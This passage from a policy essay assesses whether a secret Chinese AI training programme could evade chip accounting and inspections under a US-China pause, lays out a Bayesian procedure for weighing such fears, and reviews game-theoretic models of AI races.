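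Plan A, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives the lowest estimate of hidden computing. In it, the United States and China agree to control AI together. According to Astral Codex Ten, whose author wrote some of the scenario, the group thinks the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips because sales are recorded and large sites are visible. The group assumes that China hides the other 1.5% and uses those chips to train the most dangerous military AI it can, and calculates that this project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

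It would take so long because the secret project has only a small share of the world's computing power. In the scenario, it has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, far more than the 100,000-chip site in the earlier example. The world has about 200 million at that time, so the project's share is one four-hundredth.

Both the 1.5% and the decade warrant caution. China had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so 1.5% is about 30,000, while Epoch AI's estimates of smuggling alone differ by more than a million. Most smuggled chips are probably in ordinary commercial data centres, where inspectors with wide powers could find them, but the inspectors would have to find nearly all of them to account for 98.5% of China's total. The decade estimate also depends on how many new methods the secret project could learn from the outside world. *Additional Research for Plan A* acknowledges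 that its team members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain substantially uncertain.

Undeclared chips are also easier to hide when they are switched off. Epoch AI's central estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents have been smuggled. If half of those were never declared, running them would take about 460 megawatts. A government could keep them in a warehouse without attracting attention, but would gain nothing from them until it switched them on.

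A secret Chinese programme using tens of thousands of H100-equivalents seems quite possible today, and one using 100,000 seems difficult but not impossible. A programme using a million would take about half of the computing power China had at the end of 2025 out of ordinary use, which would be hard to miss.

### How the methods combine

Using several methods together can make detection much more likely. Suppose three independent methods have yearly chances of 50%, 40% and 30% of exposing a secret programme. These percentages are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones. The chance that all three fail in a year is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 21%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 79%. Over two years, that chance rises to 96%.

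Detection also has to come before the training finishes. Repeating Grok 4's training with 100,000 H100-equivalents would take about five months, and a 79% chance of detection over a year is only about 48% over five months. But the search could begin before the training does, because large data centres take months or years to build and satellite images can show workers clearing the land. A new secret site would be at risk of discovery for much longer than one that already existed when the agreement began.

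The 79% is too high if the methods share a weakness. In a closed state, the same security service might guard the site, control the sales records and watch the staff. If there is a 30% chance that it can defeat all three methods at once, and each method's overall yearly chance of detection stays the same, the combined chance falls from 79% to 65%. A second year raises it only to about 70%, and it can never go higher, because a service that can defeat every method this year can presumably do so next year. A fourth method would help only if that service could not defeat it too.

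Analysts can also share a weakness, as they did when they overlooked Iraq's electromagnets. Methods that depend on different people and assumptions are more useful than several versions of one method, which is a reason to combine satellites with human sources.

Combining methods also helps only when they cover the same way of cheating. A government could misuse a declared site or build an undeclared one. Suppose inspectors would discover the first 90% of the time and the second 40% of the time. A government that knows this will build the undeclared site and face a 40% chance of being caught. Baker and colleagues conclude that a system of checks is about as strong as its weakest part. Koopmanschap and Barten found that the eight proposals devote more attention to declared sites than to hidden ones, although the search for hidden sites is the part most likely to fail as the limit falls.

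More searching will also produce more false alarms. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that there are between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and probably more. If analysts wrongly suspected 2% of 1,000 such sites each year, they would raise 20 false alarms. Baker and colleagues suggest responding in steps, first with a request for an explanation, then with a focused investigation or a temporary shutdown of the site. Without such steps, each side would have to choose between ignoring a warning and accusing the other of cheating.

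### Objections and replies

A government might spread its training over many small sites, none of them large enough to stand out. Scher and Thiergart say that inspectors may therefore have to monitor fairly small data centres, since groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could work together. But spreading the work slows the training, requires heavy data traffic between sites, and creates more places where something can go wrong. If each of 20 sites had a 5% yearly chance of discovery, the chance that outsiders found at least one that year would be 64%, or somewhat less if the same people protected them all. Dispersal also doesn't defeat chip accounting, because the chips are missing from the records wherever they are.

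Better algorithms are a more serious problem. If the computing needed for a given level of ability fell by two-thirds every year, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 in two years and fewer than 4,000 in three. Governments could lower the limit to keep up, but they would then have to find ever smaller sites. They could also restrict the large experiments that developers use to find better algorithms, though nobody has worked out how much time this would gain. Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement could prevent a given level of AI forever, and see checking as a way to gain time to prepare defences. This answer is reasonable for a pause of a few years but much weaker for a permanent ban.

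Chips that already exist are a problem mainly at the start of an agreement. Inspectors can track new chips from the factory, but for chips already sold they must rely on honest declarations and old sales records. Supporters of Plan A reply that the hidden stock would be small compared with what both sides could see, and that it would fall further behind as declared sites received better chips. That holds if AI development continues under supervision, as it does in their scenario. In a complete pause, the declared sites would make no progress, and even a modest hidden stock could slowly overtake them. However, hidden chips would fail over time, and replacements would have to come from factories under inspection.

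The hardest objection to answer is that a closed society can keep its people from speaking out. Suppose 500 people know about a secret programme and each has a 0.2% chance per year of getting a warning out. The chance that at least one succeeds in a given year is about 63%. If fear and surveillance reduce each person's chance to 0.02%, it falls to about 10%. Biopreparat suggests the real figure can be lower still, since the programme had tens of thousands of staff and it took 17 years for a senior insider to reach the West.

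AI engineers are probably harder to isolate than Soviet biologists were. Many have studied or worked abroad, and colleagues elsewhere would notice if dozens of them disappeared from public life. But their government could restrict their travel or threaten their families, and they could hardly rely on legal protection from the state they were exposing. A programme for Chinese whistleblowers would therefore have to offer them and their relatives safety abroad. It would also help if the agreement required states to let inspectors privately interview engineers of the inspectors' choosing. A state that refused an interview would then be openly breaking a commitment, which is much stronger grounds for suspicion than declining to sign the agreement.

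## How to weigh the evidence: a worked assessment

People can read the same incomplete record of China's AI policy and come to opposite conclusions. A fixed procedure won't make them agree, but it can show where they disagree. It has five steps:

1. State the claim precisely enough that it could turn out to be false, with a date.
2. Name the kind of restriction: imposed, domestic, agreed or none.
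3. Choose a starting probability, from comparable cases if there are any.
4. Adjust it for each piece of evidence.
5. Compare the cost of acting on a false fear with the cost of ignoring a true one.

The consequences come last because someone who starts with them can easily go from thinking "it would be terrible if China cheated" to thinking "China would cheat".

### Adjusting for evidence

Evidence is strong when it is much more likely if a claim is true than if it is false, or the reverse. Suppose, for illustration, that a government has a 30% chance of cheating on an agreement, and that a year of inspections would catch half of cheating governments and wrongly accuse none. Out of 100 such governments, 70 would comply and have clean records, and 30 would cheat, of which 15 would also have clean records. If inspectors find nothing, the chance that the government is cheating therefore falls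 from 30% to 15 in 85, or about 18%.

Without inspectors, a year in which no cheating is exposed is almost no evidence of compliance. If 95% of cheats in closed countries would go unexposed for the year, cheats would account for 28.5 of every 98.5 clean records, and the estimated chance of cheating would fall only from 30% to 29%.

Better inspectors would make a clean record more convincing. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025), the IAEA aims for about a 90% chance of detecting a significant diversion of nuclear material. If AI inspectors did as well, only three of the 30 cheats would have clean records, and the chance that a state with a clean record was cheating would fall to 4%. The paper assumes the same detection rate for undeclared enrichment, which seems optimistic after Iraq.

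Alarms need to be assessed in the same way as the absence of alarms. If analysts correctly identified two data centres that were breaking the rules but also raised 20 false alarms, only two of their 22 accusations would be right. *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (2026), a paper on detecting forbidden AI use in academic publishing, recommends answering "insufficient evidence" in such cases, because most guesses would be wrong and each wrong one would harm someone innocent. It also recommends that a report state its starting assumptions, the evidence used, the evidence missing and the resulting probability. Intelligence agencies could usefully do the same.

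Two figures count as separate evidence only if they are independent. Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99% of AI-relevant compute is in large data centres that governments could declare. This figure adds little to the 98.5% of chips that Astral Codex Ten describes as traceable, because both figures come from Plan A.

### When to act on a fear

Suppose a false alarm (acting on the fear when it is false) does harm F, and a miss (ignoring the fear when it is true) does harm M. If the fear has probability *p* of being true, acting on it has an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × F, and ignoring it has an expected harm of *p* × M. Acting is therefore better when *p* is greater than F/(F+M). If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1+4), or 20%.

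In the inspection example, a year in which inspectors found nothing would change the decision, because it would lower the chance to 18%, which is below the threshold. Without inspectors, a year with no signs of a violation would leave the chance at 29%, which is still high enough to justify acting on the fear.

M is how much more harm would result from ignoring a true fear than from acting on it. If acting would not prevent the harm, M is small, however terrible the harm is. For example, an American refusal to slow down might stop China from taking the lead but would do little to prevent an accident in a Chinese laboratory.

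### China continues while no agreement exists

The claim is that Chinese companies would keep training larger models for at least a year if the United States slowed its own companies and nothing else changed, leaving China unrestricted. An illustrative starting probability is 90%, since governments rarely give up a valuable technology just because a rival has. Beijing's dismissal of the September proposals raises this slightly, to 94%, if a government that meant to continue would dismiss them 95% of the time and a government that was going to slow down quietly would dismiss them 50% of the time.

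Authoritarian states would almost certainly keep building AI under restriction, but that is not yet a harm. The important question for the United States is whether China would take the lead, which depends heavily on how long the slowdown lasts. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) models a follower that is six months behind and learns from the leader's work as well as its own. At first, 81% of the follower's progress comes from the leader, a figure that is derived from assumptions about the lead and the catch-up time and has not been measured. That help fades as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months, not six, to catch a leader that has stopped completely. In the model, a follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months.

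Suppose that China, if it kept building AI, would have a 10% chance of taking the lead during a six-month American slowdown and a 70% chance during a two-year one. Multiplying these by the 94% chance that China would keep building gives risks of about 9% and 66%. If the United States would tolerate a risk of up to 20%, it could accept the short slowdown but should refuse the long one. The near-certainty that China would continue is therefore a good argument against a long one-sided pause, but a poor one against a short slowdown or a shared agreement.

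### China reaches the frontier despite chip controls

The restriction here is imposed. A testable version of the claim is that, within two years and with the controls still in place, a Chinese company will release a model at least as good as the best American one on tests its developers have not seen.

Justin Lin put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at 20% at most. That is a reasonable starting point for the chance of one matching them within two years, since matching is easier but the period is shorter. If the eight-month lag measured since then and Huawei's small output are together half as likely when China is about to catch up as when it isn't, the chance falls to 11%.

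Acting on this fear would mean tightening the controls further, and an 11% chance does not justify that if the threshold for acting is 20%. It doesn't justify lifting the controls either, because the estimate assumes that they stay, and the chance without them could be much higher.

The claim also has to stay the same throughout the argument. China can already stay within a year of the frontier despite the controls, but people who offer this as proof that it will soon reach the frontier have switched to a different claim.

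### China secretly breaks a verified pause

Only this fear involves an agreed restriction: that China would secretly carry out a forbidden training run during the first year of a pause with inspections. An illustrative starting probability of 30% is at the upper end of what the research on broken agreements might justify. If inspectors would catch half of all breaches and they find none that year, the probability that China is cheating falls to 18%.

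A government deciding whether to sign has no inspection record to consult. It should mainly worry about a breach that inspectors miss, since it could respond to one they caught in time. If the chance of a breach is 30% and inspectors would miss half of breaches, the chance of a missed breach is 15%, which is also below the threshold.

Inspections may deter cheating as well as reveal it. In an illustrative example, Gan gives each country 2.5 points for a pause that both sides keep, 3.2 for a secret advance that succeeds, and 1.0 for the open race that follows if the other side finds out. With a 32% chance of detection, cheating is worth 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0, or about 2.5 points, the same as keeping the agreement. A modest chance of detection could therefore deter a government that calculates like this, although a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time.

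*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) comes to a similar conclusion. It assumes at least a 10% chance that the absence of an agreement ends in catastrophe, and caps the value of winning. Under those assumptions, cheating looks rational only to a government that believes cheating would give it three-to-one odds of winning the race. Both results depend on leaders taking the danger of a race seriously. Leaders who thought disaster very unlikely would need less incentive to cheat.

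A favourable verdict also holds only for a limited time. Compute keeps growing during a pause, so in Gan's model the time a secret programme needs to reach the frozen frontier falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 after two. Inspectors who took ten months to discover a breach would be in time at the start but too late a year later. In the same example, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the pause is worth after about 19 months, or after 32 months if monitoring costs half as much. These exact dates mean little because they depend on assumed payoffs. But an 18% risk that seems acceptable in the first year could be too high in the third, even if inspectors have still found nothing.

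### The same fears under other assumptions

Suppose a hawk thinks a Chinese lead could mean permanent domination and rates a miss as nine times worse than a false alarm, which gives a threshold of 10%. A sceptic thinks the two errors are equally bad, which gives 50%. They also start from different probabilities and trust the evidence to different degrees. The hawk suspects that China keeps its best models secret and that inspectors would miss 80% of breaches, while the sceptic thinks inspectors would miss only 30%. The table's figures are all illustrative, and arrows show the adjustment for evidence.

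| | Middle view | Hawk | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for acting | 20% | 10% | 50% |
| China continues while no agreement exists | 90% → 94% | 98% → 99% | 70% → 82% |
| China takes the lead during a six-month American slowdown | 9% | 40% | 2% |
| China reaches the frontier within two years despite the controls | 20% → 11% | 40% → 35% | 10% → 4% |
| China is secretly breaking a verified pause, after a clean year | 30% → 18% | 50% → 44% | 15% → 5% |

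All three expect China to continue if there is no agreement, so there is little point in arguing about that. They disagree about what would follow. The hawk would refuse even a short slowdown, tighten the controls and leave the pause, while the other two would do none of these. Someone with the middle view's probabilities and the hawk's threshold would also tighten the controls and leave the pause. On those two decisions, the disagreement is about how bad each outcome would be, and more facts about China might not resolve it.

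The hawk's objection to a pause depends on doubts about inspection as well as distrust of China. If inspectors could catch 90% of breaches, a year with no detected breaches would reduce the hawk's estimate from 50% to 9%, just below the threshold. The hawk therefore has a good reason to support research on verification. The sceptic would stay in the pause even without inspectors, because 15% is already far below 50%, but should be a little uncomfortable relying on a promise that nobody checks.

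### Why false alarms are costly

The decision rule treats the probability that the fear is correct as fixed, but in a security dilemma, acting on a fear can make it come true, because one side's precaution looks like a threat to the other. If the United States speeds up because it expects China to race, Chinese leaders may decide they have to race too.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that China would race whatever the United States did. If China would otherwise hold back, there is a 60% chance that American acceleration would lead it to race. If the United States accelerates, the chance of a Chinese race is then 30% + 0.6 × 70%, or 72%, and more than half of that comes from the acceleration. Observers who saw the race would probably conclude that the fear had been right all along. Provoking a race also makes a false alarm more harmful. If it doubles F while M stays the same, the threshold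 in the middle view rises from 20% to 33%.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing makes opponents more likely to race. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, apply this to China, which they think does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence but might feel compelled to if the race narrative takes hold. They point out that neither the United States nor China has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. The two papers share two authors, so the second isn't an independent opinion, and it can only judge what China does in public. Even if it is wrong about China, one of its proposals would probably do little harm, which is that the United States share safety research, as it shared information with the Soviet Union about devices that hinder the unauthorised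 use of nuclear weapons.

### Two models of a race

Hostility can make a race more dangerous even if nobody breaks a promise. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

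A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity". A team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team cuts its safety precautions until the added risk outweighs the better chance of winning. The table applies the model's formulas to two teams whose capabilities range from 0 to 1, so the largest possible gap in ability matters as much as dropping all precautions.

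| What the teams know | Chance of disaster, enmity 1 | Chance of disaster, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% |

Fear of domination works like enmity in this model, because someone who thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster will accept a large risk of disaster to stop the rival. More competitors also increase the danger when everyone's capability is known. With five teams and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster rises from 67% to 83%.

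The model leaves out the possibility of stopping. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can stop for good, and note that their model may also apply to the United States and China. The danger lasts as long as either firm keeps advancing. When the danger is high enough, each firm would prefer to stop if the other did, and both do stop if each can see immediately that the other has. If a firm learns this only after a delay, whoever stops first loses ground in the meantime, and with a long enough delay, neither may ever stop.

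Distrust makes this worse. If each firm suspects strongly enough that the other would never stop, every equilibrium of the model is a race that continues until disaster, even when both would have been willing to stop.

Information has different effects in the two models. In Armstrong and his colleagues' model, ignorance of everyone's capabilities is always safest, partly because a team that knows its rival is close has more reason to cut corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, seeing quickly that a rival has stopped usually helps both to stop, although at middling levels of trust it can also tempt each to wait for the other to go first. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the same economists find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while. These results are compatible because knowing how close a rival is differs from knowing whether it has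 stopped. Inspectors in a pause should therefore report whether forbidden training is taking place and reveal as little as possible about each side's capabilities.

### When restraint invites exploitation

Hawks can reply that a rival may exploit restraint, and some advocates of a pause accept this. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in a state's own interest if losing control of AI would be costly enough. But their model has four possible situations, and in one, "Subversion", the hawks' fear comes true because the leading state pauses to avoid a catastrophe while the state behind it races to overtake. In another, "Trust", both would like to pause together but each worries that the other will take advantage. Two of the researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for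 such limits, so their acknowledgement of the problem carries some weight.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. In its model, if winning brings a big enough advantage, players race no matter how large the possible catastrophe is. Since everyone shares the catastrophe, a player that waits may suffer it anyway. A government can also use a pause to prepare to resume, as the Soviet Union did before its 1961 nuclear tests.

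Whether restraint works therefore depends on why the rival is building AI. Restraint can reassure a government that is racing out of fear, but it gives one that is racing for advantage a chance to get ahead. The two are hard to tell apart from outside because both buy chips and train models. A small, reversible step could help distinguish them. For example, the United States could delay its largest training runs for three months and offer to extend the delay if China admitted inspectors. A frightened government would have good reason to accept, and an opportunistic one would gain only three months. The United States could tolerate that delay under the middle view's assumptions, though the hawk would still object.

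### Common errors

Most of these mistakes exaggerate the fear, but two of them can make people too relaxed.

| Error | Sign of it | Usual effect on the fear |
|---|---|---|
| Switching claims | The evidence is a chip factory and the conclusion is about breaking treaties | Raises it |
| Counting one source several times | Every report leads back to the same poll, official or research group | Strengthens whatever that source claimed |
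| Reading silence as guilt | The speaker can't describe what innocence would look like | Raises it |
| Reading silence as innocence | Nobody can say who looked, or where | Lowers it |
| Forgetting false alarms | A warning comes without any figure for how often such warnings are wrong | Raises it |
| Mixing up cost and probability | The answer to "how likely is it?" is "we can't afford to be wrong" | Raises it |
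| Testing only the rival | The same act counts as prudence at home and aggression abroad | Raises it |
| Ignoring one's own influence | A forecast of China's behaviour doesn't depend on what the United States does | Hides the cost of provoking a race |
| Treating unlikely as harmless | The argument ends at "they probably wouldn't" | Lowers it |

### Observations that should change the estimate

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with limits on AI research, including ways to find secret projects. Most would need an agreement, but outsiders can already watch for some of the signs below.

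These should raise the fear:

- Chinese models match the best American ones on tests their developers have not seen, which would be evidence of ability.
- Beijing moves scarce chips and leading researchers from competing companies into one or two closed laboratories, which would suggest an intention to race.
- Chinese buyers pass licensed American chips to forbidden users with official approval, which would be evidence of broken promises.
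- Under an agreement, inspectors can't account for large numbers of chips, or China refuses an inspection or interview that it had promised to allow.

These should lower it:

- The lag between Chinese and American models grows for a year or more.
- Beijing delays or stops a valuable model because of a danger other than its political content, and outsiders can confirm it.
- China promptly reports a serious AI accident that embarrasses it.
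- China lets inspectors choose which sites to visit, including undeclared ones, and they find nothing.
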